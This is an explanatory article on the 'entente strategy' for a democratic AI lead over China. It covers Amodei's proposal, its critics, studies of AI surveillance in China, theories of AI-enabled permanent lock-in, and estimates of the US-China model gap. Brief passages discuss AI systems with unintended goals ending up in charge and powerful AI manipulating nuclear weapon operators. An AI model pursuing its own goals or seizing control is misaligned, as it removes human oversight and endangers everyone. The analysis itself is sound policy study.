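# The entente strategy: a democratic coalition racing to a decisive lead in AI

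## What the strategy proposes

The entente strategy is a proposal for how democracies should handle the arrival of very capable artificial intelligence (AI). A coalition of democracies centred on the United States would get clearly ahead of its rivals in AI, keep them from acquiring the means to catch up, and use its lead to set the terms on which those rivals share in the technology. Its supporters mainly have China in mind. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, publicly named the strategy in October 2024, though some of the ideas were older. He described it in a few paragraphs of a long and mostly hopeful essay about medicine, poverty and government. Since then, the US government has adopted parts of the strategy, and critics have attacked both its means and its aim.

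### The text of October 2024

Most of Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes the benefits AI could bring. He guesses that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, with similar gains in mental health and, with less confidence, in the economies of poor countries. He is less optimistic about peace and government. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will inherently favour democracy, since it also makes propaganda and surveillance more effective. He concludes that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI (roughly, AI that matches the best human experts in most fields and can act on its own) is created. The entente strategy is his "current guess" at how they can get it.

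In Amodei's proposal, the coalition first seeks a lead in AI by three means. It secures its supply chain, meaning the firms and countries that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them. It scales quickly by building bigger data centres and training bigger models, because developers have found that models become more capable when trained with more computing power and data. It also blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

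Once it has the lead, the coalition would use AI-based military superiority as a stick. As a carrot, it would offer to share the benefits of powerful AI with a widening group of countries in exchange for their support for its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries access to civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the worst adversaries would become isolated. He hopes they would eventually be better off accepting the same bargain as everyone else, giving up competition with the democracies in order to receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger opponent.

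Amodei names no member or adversary countries in the passage, and he gives no figure for how large the lead should be. He says the plan will be very difficult, will need close cooperation between private AI companies and democratic governments, and will require "extraordinarily wise decisions" about the balance between carrot and stick.

If the whole strategy worked, Amodei writes, the result could be an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and for some years afterwards no state or bloc could match the United States and its allies. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama had argued, from 1989 on, that history had reached its end in the sense that liberal democracy had no serious ideological competitor left. Amodei first mentions Fukuyama as a warning. He writes that the final triumph of liberal democracy has not happened, that the belief that trade would liberalise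 China proved wrong, and that a second cold war seems to be on the way. The advantage democracies held in 1991 did not last, and Amodei looks to AI for a way to make it last this time. His only explanation of how is that democracies may be able to "parlay" their superiority in AI into something durable.

Amodei also hopes that AI can change politics inside the autocracies. Democratic governments with better AI could counter propaganda and open channels of information that autocracies lack the technical ability to block. Dissidents might carry an AI adviser at least as skilled as Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. These hopes conflict with the bargain, because a ruling party would have reason to ask whether accepting the coalition's terms would leave it in power for long. Amodei does not address this question.

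The plan also has no step for keeping the AI itself under control. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #86* (October 2024), described the essay as an outline of what people could do with powerful AI if they had already solved the problems of control and alignment (giving an AI system the goals its makers intend). Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, based his reply, *The Hopium Wars* (also October 2024), on this omission.

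### Where the name comes from

In diplomacy, an entente is looser than an alliance. Its members cooperate against a common danger but leave open whether they would fight for each other, as Britain and France did in 1904. Amodei does not explain why he chose the word. His coalition would probably need firmer commitments than an entente involves, because a single member could undermine the effort to keep advanced chips from a rival by selling them.

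In a footnote, Amodei credits the name to a forthcoming paper from RAND, the American policy research organisation. He says the paper has the same title and lays out roughly the same strategy. Two years later, no RAND paper with that title appears to be public. RAND may have abandoned it, published it under another name or kept it for a restricted readership. Tegmark also wrote that RAND called the strategy the "entente", though he named no RAND document. He added that other people privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China".

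RAND researchers have since published quite different advice, so the strategy should not be treated as RAND's position. The closest to Amodei is *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* (2025), which presents allies as a key American advantage because they control inputs to the AI supply chain, can open or close their own markets, and have their own ties to powerful third countries. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) set out six archetypal strategies and looked for first steps that would make sense under any of them. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the United States resilient enough to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes, and they state explicitly that this is not a strategy for winning the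 race.

### Earlier and parallel statements

The closest thing in print to the missing paper may be *Defense Against The AI Dark Arts*, which the Hoover Institution at Stanford published in December 2024, two months after Amodei's essay. In it, Zelikow, Cuéllar, Schmidt and Jason Matheny, RAND's president, write that the United States must start working very hard with allies to secure a democratic advantage in the most advanced AI. They emphasise defence, arguing that governments have been occupied with whether private AI products are safe and also need to find out what dangerous enemies could do with the best AI, and to counter it. Because the expertise is in companies, they say, this calls for a public-private partnership on a historic scale. They single out powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a special risk, and want governments to be able to assess the dangers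 independently before developers release them.

Their coalition has three overlapping circles: a core of states that take part in the common defence, a second circle of AI producers, and a wide outer circle of countries worried about the risks. The core resembles Amodei's coalition, but countries join the outer circle out of shared worry rather than to obtain benefits, which is why members join Amodei's.

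Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more dramatic case in June 2024 in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He extrapolated the growth in computing power and the improvement of AI methods, and concluded that AI able to do the work of a human researcher was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. Such systems could then take over AI research and produce far more capable successors, perhaps within a year or so. He argued that whoever had those successors first would hold a decisive economic and military advantage. The United States and its allies therefore had to get there before China, stop China from stealing the results, and keep a lead large enough to let them slow down when safety required it. He expected the American government to end up running the effort. Once it was clear that the democracies would win, he wanted them to offer China a share of the peaceful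 benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting their rules on the spread of the technology.

The outline of Amodei's bargain was circulating four months before he named it. Aschenbrenner would have the coalition make its offer to the rival at the moment of victory, while Amodei would have it win over other countries first and rely heavily on isolation to persuade the rival.

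Anthropic has kept the first half of the strategy in its public positions. After the February 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, it said that democracies must lead in AI, that authoritarian countries must not use it to establish global military dominance, and that governments should pay much more attention to the supply chain of chips and chipmaking equipment. The statement does not use the word *entente* or mention a bargain with rivals. Amodei returned to the dangers of AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, and in May 2026 Anthropic published two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028.

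### The technology and the lead

Amodei uses the term "powerful AI" because he finds the more common term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), imprecise and too associated with science fiction. He means AI that is probably similar in form to today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, but that could design experiments, run laboratory robots and direct teams of people. He calls it "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a "country" because an operator can run many copies of one model at once. The copies would also work quickly, since Amodei estimates that the systems of 2024 already read and wrote 10 to 100 times faster than people. AGI usually refers to somewhat less capable AI. Tegmark, following Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, defines it as AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks at least at human level. In 2024 Amodei thought powerful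 AI could arrive as early as 2026, or much later. After the Paris summit, Anthropic said in a statement that it could arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would almost certainly arrive by 2030.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A model that was at the frontier one year may be unremarkable and free to download the next.

Compute is the computing power developers use to train and run models. It comes from specialised chips, which the largest data centres hold by the hundred thousand. Chips are the easiest to withhold of all the things a developer needs. Ideas spread through published papers and the engineers who know them, and a thief who gets hold of a model's files can copy them at no cost. Chips, however, have to be manufactured and shipped, and very few firms can make the best ones. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan,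 and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. All of these firms are based in the United States or in places friendly to it, so a coalition can consider cutting off a rival. Amodei argued in a later statement on American AI leadership that the real risk to the American position was filling China's data centres with US chips that China cannot make for itself. By the same reasoning, the coalition could no longer hold China back by withholding chips once Chinese firms could make comparable ones in quantity.

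Recursive self-improvement means that AI does the research that produces its more capable successors. Developers have gone some way towards it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming behind Anthropic's products, including its AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put the figure at more than 80% of the code the company merged. Writing code under human direction is much less than running a research programme. If AI came to run one, the leader's models would speed up work on its next models, and a lead of a few months might grow when it would otherwise have closed. Amodei expected in 2024 that AI would probably help to build better AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people imagine, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns once progress is limited by other things, such as the time experiments take. Aschenbrenner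 expected a much larger effect, so that even a short lead could settle the contest. On Amodei's view, the coalition would have to keep working to stay ahead.

In this debate, a lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. If a Chinese laboratory can do in December what an American one could do in May, the American lead is seven months. Amodei worries about the United States having no lead. He told the interviewer Jordan Schneider that if the United States and China stay evenly matched, both will have rational economic and military reasons to keep advancing the technology, and nothing will restrain either country.

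A lead is decisive when rivals can neither resist the leader's terms nor catch up in time to matter. Amodei's passage does not use the word "decisive", and his coalition seeks a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one". Critics such as Tegmark and some supporters, including Aschenbrenner, read the strategy as seeking a decisive lead. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) reports a similar belief in American national security circles, where people picture a sprint that the first country to introduce AGI will win within a few years. The paper rejects that picture and proposes a marathon, won by the country that spreads AI most widely. The choice between the two has practical consequences. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises about the aftermath of AGI, in which participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage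 wanted a more aggressive American response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures.

The last stage of Amodei's plan seems to need a longer lead than the word "temporary" suggests. Adversaries give in because they would otherwise face a superior foe, so the lead has to last long enough for the coalition to turn better AI into weapons in the field, bring in other countries, and convince a hostile government that it cannot win. Amodei himself insists that even a country of geniuses would face physical limits, including in building hardware. A lead of a few months could fit his wording but end before the coalition had anything to bargain with.

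### What the coalition would have to do

The whole strategy rests on the premise that a lead for the democracies is worth having, which some critics deny. If that premise holds, the coalition faces seven tasks, each with its own assumption.

1. Gain the lead, and know that it has it. This assumes that restrictions on chips slow a rival down more than they push it to build an industry of its own, and that someone can measure the gap.
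2. Choose who builds the AI: private companies, a government or a consortium of allies. Whoever it is, the plan assumes that the builder will serve the coalition's purposes and can protect its models from theft.
3. Keep the AI under control while racing. Either the solutions arrive as fast as the capabilities do, or the lead is long enough for the coalition to slow down and wait for them.
4. Choose the members. Some of the countries with the most money and energy to offer are not democracies, so the coalition must manage without them or admit them and assume that its purpose survives.
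5. Share the benefits. The assumption is that other countries want American AI enough to accept conditions, and that what they receive does not equip them, or a rival, to compete.
6. Get through the period before the lead is decisive. A rival that sees itself falling behind must not respond with sabotage or an attack, or the coalition must be able to withstand it.
7. Turn the lead into terms. This assumes that superiority in AI becomes a kind of power that a rival has to respect, and that the rival believes the coalition will keep its side of the bargain.

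## Why its supporters want democracies to lead

Supporters mainly argue that democracies should lead in AI to prevent authoritarian lock-in, meaning a dictatorship that AI makes permanent or nearly so. Past dictatorships have usually ended, often because the ruler died or the army changed sides. Supporters fear that AI could prevent most such endings. Amodei mentioned this fear briefly in 2024 and devoted a section to it in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published on 26 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

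His argument has roughly five steps:

1. Dictators depend on other people. Soldiers, police officers and censors have to carry out the orders, and many of them have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be.
2. Powerful AI could do these people's work.
3. A regime that no longer needs them loses the main limit on its repression. Its subjects have no powerful AI of their own, so they would find it very hard to overthrow.
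4. AI helps to build better AI, so the country in front may pull further ahead. If that country is a dictatorship, it could use its advantage to dominate others.
5. Only comparably powerful AI could stop it, so democracies have to get there first.

Dictators have historically needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Armed drones would presumably have attacked on command.

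The steps about soldiers and police concern the danger a regime poses to its own people, and the step about a growing lead concerns the danger to everyone else. A lead for the democracies addresses the foreign danger much better than the domestic one, and the argument is weakest where it moves between the two.

### The four tools

Amodei worries most about four uses of AI. He grants that some of them are legitimate for defence, but thinks that by their nature they tend to favour autocracies.

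Fully autonomous weapons come first on Amodei's list. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones, with powerful AI controlling each one and a still more powerful AI coordinating them across the world. Such a force could defeat any army, and it could suppress dissent at home by following every citizen around. Of the items on the list, it would most directly replace soldiers who might refuse to fire. It is also the furthest from existing technology. Amodei notes that most drones used in Ukraine are not fully autonomous.

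A government could use a sufficiently powerful AI for surveillance. The AI could probably break into any computer system, and could then read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. Amodei thinks a government might be able to list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who have never said so, and stamp out disloyalty before it spreads.

Amodei thinks personalized AI propaganda could "essentially" brainwash many people, perhaps most, because an agent that had known someone for years could use that knowledge to shape all of their opinions. His evidence is that present chatbots already have a strong hold on some users, who fall in love with them or lose touch with reality. This falls well short of showing that a government could gain such a hold over a whole population, many of whom would know who was running the chatbot.

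The last tool is strategic advice, which Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck" after the statesman who unified Germany. He expects it to improve a government's diplomacy, military planning and research, as well as its use of the other three tools. Democracies would want it for the same purposes.

### Whom Amodei fears

Amodei ranks the actors who might misuse AI by their access to it, their existing political power and their history of repression. He puts the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) first because China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already runs a high-tech surveillance state, which it has used to repress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the country's west. He adds that he has no hostility toward China and that the Chinese people are the most likely victims.

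Democracies that are competitive in AI come next. They normally have safeguards against turning the army and the intelligence services on their own citizens. In the United States these include the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts using the army to enforce the law. But AI tools need so few operators that a government might bypass these safeguards, and Amodei thinks some democracies are already letting them erode.

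He is less worried about non-democratic countries that host large data centres but don't develop frontier models, though their governments could seize the machines and use the AI running on them. He ranks AI companies last. They have the models and expertise, and some have daily contact with hundreds of millions of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. He admits that this is "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of an AI company.

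The list includes the governments that would lead the coalition and the companies that would build its AI. Amodei compares armed democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it.

### Deterrence and countermeasures

One objection is that nuclear weapons already prevent conquest, because a country facing an unbeatable drone army could threaten a nuclear response. Amodei replies that he is not sure this threat would still work against powerful AI, which might find ways to locate and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or disable the satellites that detect launches. Even if the weapons still worked, an attacker might assume that nobody would start a nuclear war over a swarm of drones. A takeover by surveillance and propaganda might also never present a clear moment to respond. He concedes that all of this may be infeasible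 but argues that the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence. The same uncertainty would apply to China's deterrent if the coalition had the better AI.

Another objection is that defences will improve along with the attacks. Drones can fight drones, security software can get better, and people may learn to resist propaganda. Amodei answers that each of these defences would need AI about as powerful as the attacker's, so the outcome depends on the balance of power in AI.

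This reply supports only parity, not the lead the strategy calls for, because its defence against a hostile "country of geniuses" is another of similar size and ability. Amodei's case for a lead relies on recursive self-improvement, which he thinks could put the leader out of reach. In 2024 he expected only a modest effect, but in January 2026 he wrote that the loop had already started at Anthropic and that AI might be one or two years from building its next generation autonomously. If his 2024 view was right, a balance between rival powers could be fairly stable, and the case for a clear lead is much weaker.

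### Unrest and facial recognition in China

Nobody has yet run a dictatorship with powerful AI, so the evidence has to come from weaker technology. The most careful study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), examined whether Chinese police buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether the technology helps suppress it.

They took 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports, counting protests, political demands and threats such as boycotts. They then searched almost three million government purchasing contracts for those between 7,837 facial-recognition firms and the police or other security agencies. This let them compare prefectures, the level of government below the province, from one quarter to the next.

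When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. Something else, such as a booming local economy, might have caused both, so the researchers repeated the test using only the part of unrest that they could predict from the weather. A thunderstorm can keep people off the streets, but it gives police no obvious reason to buy facial recognition. An algorithm searched 18 weather measurements, along with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, for the combinations that best predicted local unrest. With this method, the effect was larger, at about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

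The technology's effect on unrest was harder to measure because the police buy the most where they expect the most trouble, so a simple comparison would make the technology look useless. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared prefectures when the weather favoured protest. The same weather led to less unrest where the police had already accumulated more facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in the technology reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, and a similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together halved it. Cameras without the AI made no difference. AI bought for places such as hospitals and schools also made no difference, which suggests that the result does not simply reflect better-run or more modern local governments.

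These estimates have weaknesses. In two of the four versions of the test for AI alone, the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. And although the weather is close to random, the amount of AI the police had bought is not, so some unmeasured difference between prefectures could still be affecting the estimates.

The study also bears on whether AI can replace the people a regime depends on. A year after a police department bought facial recognition technology, it was hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of its recruits were going to desk jobs. The regime needed fewer people on patrol, but it needed skilled staff to interpret what the AI produced. The technology changed which people the regime relied on, but Amodei's argument requires AI to replace far more of them.

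Repression also helped the industry. Within two years of winning their first security contract in a place with recent unrest, firms had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Much of the new software was for commercial customers, and the firms became three times as likely to start exporting. The researchers suggest that access to government data, such as street camera footage, was part of the reason. This result is troubling for supporters of the strategy, who might otherwise have hoped that a repressive government would stifle its own AI firms and fall behind.

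The researchers do not think that China owes its political stability mainly to AI, or its progress in AI mainly to repression. They measured a reduction in the kind of protest that depends on the weather, which falls far short of showing that AI can make a regime impossible to remove.

### Selling the tools abroad

Amodei fears that AI-enabled repression could also become the norm in autocracies that buy surveillance technology from China. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same group of economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) compiled 1,636 export deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, mainly from company announcements and news reports. China had the most, with 250, followed by the United States with 215.

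The larger difference was in the customers. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to export surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, as classified by a standard index of regime type. This estimate allows for China's trade in other advanced technologies such as robotics. American exports showed no such difference. Three of the 23 American firms in the data had banned some of these sales, but the results were much the same before the first ban in 2018.

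Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years when they had unrest at home, but mature democracies were not. Purchases did not rise in the years before the unrest. In the countries that bought most during unrest, the quality of elections then declined on measures such as whether the opposition could run freely. One of 21 heavy buyers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 light buyers.

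Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the imports caused the decline. They think a government tightening control may buy surveillance technology and rig elections as part of the same effort, and they found that such governments also bought more Chinese weapons at these times. The comparison of heavy and light buyers rests on six countries that became democracies. Governments that want these tools can also get them from American firms, and imports from the United States during unrest were associated with a similar, though less precisely measured, decline.

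This both supports the entente strategy and poses a difficulty for it. Chinese exports seem to reach the governments most likely to use them for repression. But neither the Chinese police nor their foreign counterparts needed powerful AI, so a coalition could have a long lead at the frontier without ending the trade in older and cheaper systems. To end that trade, the coalition would have to control what its own companies sell and persuade other countries not to buy from China.

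More recent cases involve language models, which can sort through what people write as well as recognise their faces. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) collects several of them. Russia's Oculus project uses automated text detection to filter online content and monitor people who share restricted material. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, banned a group of accounts that had used it to debug code for a social media monitoring tool and to analyse screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests. The same users had drafted promotional material about sending the tool's findings to Chinese embassies and to agents watching protests overseas. These cases show that people working for or near governments want such tools, but not how well the tools work. The ChatGPT case also shows that an American lead does not prevent a foreign security service from using American AI,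 because the company still has to notice the misuse and stop it.

### Could a regime become permanent?

The studies of facial recognition cover less than 15 years. The claim that AI could make a regime last indefinitely is theoretical. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) defend it in the most detail, in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and conclude that an institution with such AI could keep pursuing its original goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

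They reach that conclusion by looking at what has made institutions change in the past, including ageing and death, new values and foreign intervention, and asking whether AI could remove each cause.

A ruler's death matters because successors want different things. An AI system could hold a detailed record of the ruler's values, or even an emulation of the ruler's mind, and apply it to situations the ruler never foresaw. Digital error correction would keep the record from degrading, and copies in many places would protect it from accidents.

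Values also change among the people who carry out orders. Human officials always have aims of their own, but an institution could build AI officials that have only its aims, and test them in simulated crises before giving them any power. If experience gradually changed how they behaved, the institution could have a fresh copy of the original system judge any important decision. It could also ask many slightly different systems and follow the majority. In the extreme case, it could forbid lines of thought that might lead its AI to doubt the founding values, though this would end progress in philosophy.

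The remaining threat would come from enemies, but an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance could build loyal AI systems in far greater numbers than everyone else. It would also have the resources to watch everyone closely enough to prevent them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman state that they are describing what would be feasible and saying little about how likely it is. They also assume that someone works out how to make AI reliably pursue the goals its owners choose. If nobody does, they expect that AI systems with other goals could end up in charge, and the dictator would lose power along with everyone else. One of the main disputes about the race is how to weigh this loss of control against authoritarian lock-in.

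Holden Karnofsky, who argued that this could be the most important century in history partly because of lock-in, called his own treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*. At the time, he could point only to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. The later work is far more thorough, but it is still an argument about technology that does not exist, and it would be surprising if every step held.

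The theory's strongest claim applies to an institution that dominates the world. A Chinese dictatorship facing a stronger coalition would still have to worry about foreign intervention, so supporters can argue that a democratic lead preserves at least one way the dictatorship could end. But the theory applies to any set of values, and *AGI and Lock-in* points out that liberal democracy may need some kinds of stability to survive in the long run. The same technology could make Amodei's "eternal 1991" last, along with any mistakes the winners had made by then.

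### What a lead leaves untouched in China

Even if the coalition wins the race, the people most exposed to AI-enabled repression would still be living under the CCP. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a critical essay, calls Amodei's argument "strange" because he concedes that the Chinese people would suffer most and offers this as a reason to build weapons for the United States.

Critics can also draw on Amodei's own essay. He warns that even if several powers had powerful AI and none could overcome the others, the world could divide into autocratic spheres like those in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each repressing its own population. He uses the example to show that autocracy would be dangerous even without world conquest, but it also means that defending the democracies does not free anyone in China. He says in a footnote that denying China chips could slow it down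 by a few years at most. If so, the coalition would only delay powerful AI in China, and the CCP might not need frontier AI to control its own population.

Supporters reply that the lead is only a means. Amodei says a coalition with predominance in AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. He wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and an international taboo under which large-scale AI surveillance and propaganda could in some cases count as crimes against humanity. He also goes further, suggesting that autocracy may be an unacceptable form of government once powerful AI exists, much as feudalism became unworkable after the industrial revolution.

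These measures would address repression inside China if they worked, but they give the CCP even less reason to accept the bargain that the 2024 plan depends on. Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference would make a deal easier to reach, but it would leave Chinese citizens under a government with all four of the tools Amodei describes. Supporters have to decide how much of the domestic danger they would accept, and Amodei has not said how much he would.

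### The same tools at home

Amodei does not assume that democracies will behave well. He says they should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* treats this rule as the essay's central thesis.

He regards two of the four tools, domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, as entirely illegitimate, and he does not think existing law is enough to prevent them. The American government could probably record every conversation in public without violating the constitution. Until now the recordings would have been of little use, because nobody could have listened to them all, but AI could transcribe them and build up a picture of most citizens' loyalties. He would support new civil liberties legislation, or even a constitutional amendment.

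He does not want to ban autonomous weapons or strategic advice, since democracies may need both to defend themselves. He fears there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests direct oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. AI companies could publicly commit not to stockpile military hardware or use their products for propaganda, and he wants others to watch the companies and their ties to government carefully.

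The natural objection is that nothing enforces these promises. A company can withdraw a public commitment, and Amodei's general rule depends on someone deciding what would make a democracy too much like its adversaries. In wartime, the government that wanted the weapon would probably make that decision. Legislation and oversight are stronger, but they face the problem his own argument began with. Laws against turning an army on its citizens work partly because officers will refuse an illegal order. If AI takes over the officers' work, a court or legislature could rule against the government and have nobody in a position to enforce the ruling. Amodei sees this danger, and he calls for more fingers on the button to put some of those people back. But a coalition that believes it is in a close race will be tempted to leave them out, because human approval takes time.

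Anthropic, which makes this argument, stands to gain from policies of arming democracies with AI and withholding chips from its Chinese competitors. The Decoder reports that some critics accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. These interests are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

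The export study is somewhat reassuring about democracies. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that mature democracies bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, and no consistent decline in the quality of their elections when they bought it. The same technology seems to have different effects under different institutions, as supporters would expect. But the data end in 2021, before any government had AI like today's, and the researchers grouped weak democracies with autocracies. The reassurance therefore applies to a coalition member only while its institutions remain strong, and Amodei believes that some are already weakening.

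## Gaining the lead and measuring it

A coalition that wants to stay ahead of China in AI can get more chips for its own developers, leave China with fewer, and keep Chinese companies from copying its models. The first happens largely through the market. According to the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they have far less to spend. American demand for chips also exceeds supply, and Amazon says it will not have enough computing power for its customers this year or next. When the US government keeps a chip out of China, another buyer, usually an American one, takes it.

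Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks China is held back by its supply of advanced chips and of the fast memory they need. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that China's engineers and electricity, though plentiful, will not decide who leads. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot make up for missing chips.

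### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Amodei's 2024 essay gave no figure for the lead. *2028*, a policy paper that Anthropic published in May 2026, says that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities if they act now. The paper then describes two scenarios for 2028.

In the first scenario, the US government has tightened its controls. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, so when an American company releases a much better model in 2028, China has no comparable model until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI, and the United States has considerable leverage over Beijing on trade and AI governance.

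In the second scenario, the government has left the gaps in its export controls open or loosened the controls further. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces. Because Chinese companies can meet their needs at home with American chips they buy, smuggle or rent, they can export older Chinese-made chips, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries.

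Anthropic does not say how likely either scenario is, and it leaves out two others. China might catch up despite tighter controls, through better algorithms or a breakthrough in chipmaking. The United States might stay well ahead even without tighter controls. Leaving these out makes the outcome seem to depend entirely on American policy.

The paper's optimism rests on two estimates. An analysis of the product plans of Nvidia and Huawei, China's leading chip designer, found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. A single study also estimates that if the United States strengthens its restrictions, it will have access to roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Unlike the first estimate, which compares the output of two companies, this one compares the compute each country can use, whoever made the chips.

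Anthropic asks for three things:

1. Close the loopholes. The government would act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad, restrict more chipmaking equipment, and spend more on enforcement.
2. Protect American models. Congress would make clear that large-scale copying of a model through its answers is illegal, and companies would share what they know about the copiers with each other and the government.
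3. Promote American AI abroad, so that Chinese suppliers do not get established there first.

The paper does not explain why 12 to 24 months would be enough. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead was far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian concluded from their policies that they wanted the lead to be as large as possible. Amodei uses almost those words in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September 2026 essay on slowing AI development, where the lead is meant to give democracies room to slow down.

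### How far behind China is

None of the main measurements puts China even 12 months behind. They disagree about the exact gap, partly because they measure different things.

The broadest official estimate of the American lead comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, on cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

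CAISI uses a method from school exam marking. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and looks for the American model whose ability matches the Chinese one's. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale, close to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months older. The best American model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task were about 14 times DeepSeek's.

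DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI's figure differs because it used different tests. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model scored nearly the same on the mathematics tests, but on a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek's model 44%. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, for public tests. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because it chose its tests before it knew the results and kept some of them private.

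The UK AI Security Institute asks a narrower question, how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber skills. The best open-weight models are Chinese. Jack Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the institute found DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. On 70 tests of specific skills, GLM-5.2 performed closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. The gap was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack.

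A later result makes it harder to say that China is catching up in this field. The two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model did better at offensive cyber tasks than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. CAISI cautions that its overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is less certain than its scores for other models, because it rests on one benchmark of 41 tasks.

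The research group Epoch AI put the gap in general ability between Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 at six to seven months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 2026). 80,000 Hours gives a similar figure of six and a half months, based on dozens of tests.

In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found what seemed a much smaller gap, measured in test scores. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* describes the firm's analysis of LiveBench, a public benchmark on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. The difference in scores is a poor measure of time, because a few extra points near the top of a test may take many months to gain.

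The measured gap also depends on timing, and looks smallest just after a Chinese release and largest just after an American one. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, placed the Chinese model Kimi K3 third in the world in July. The Korea Times reported in *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models.

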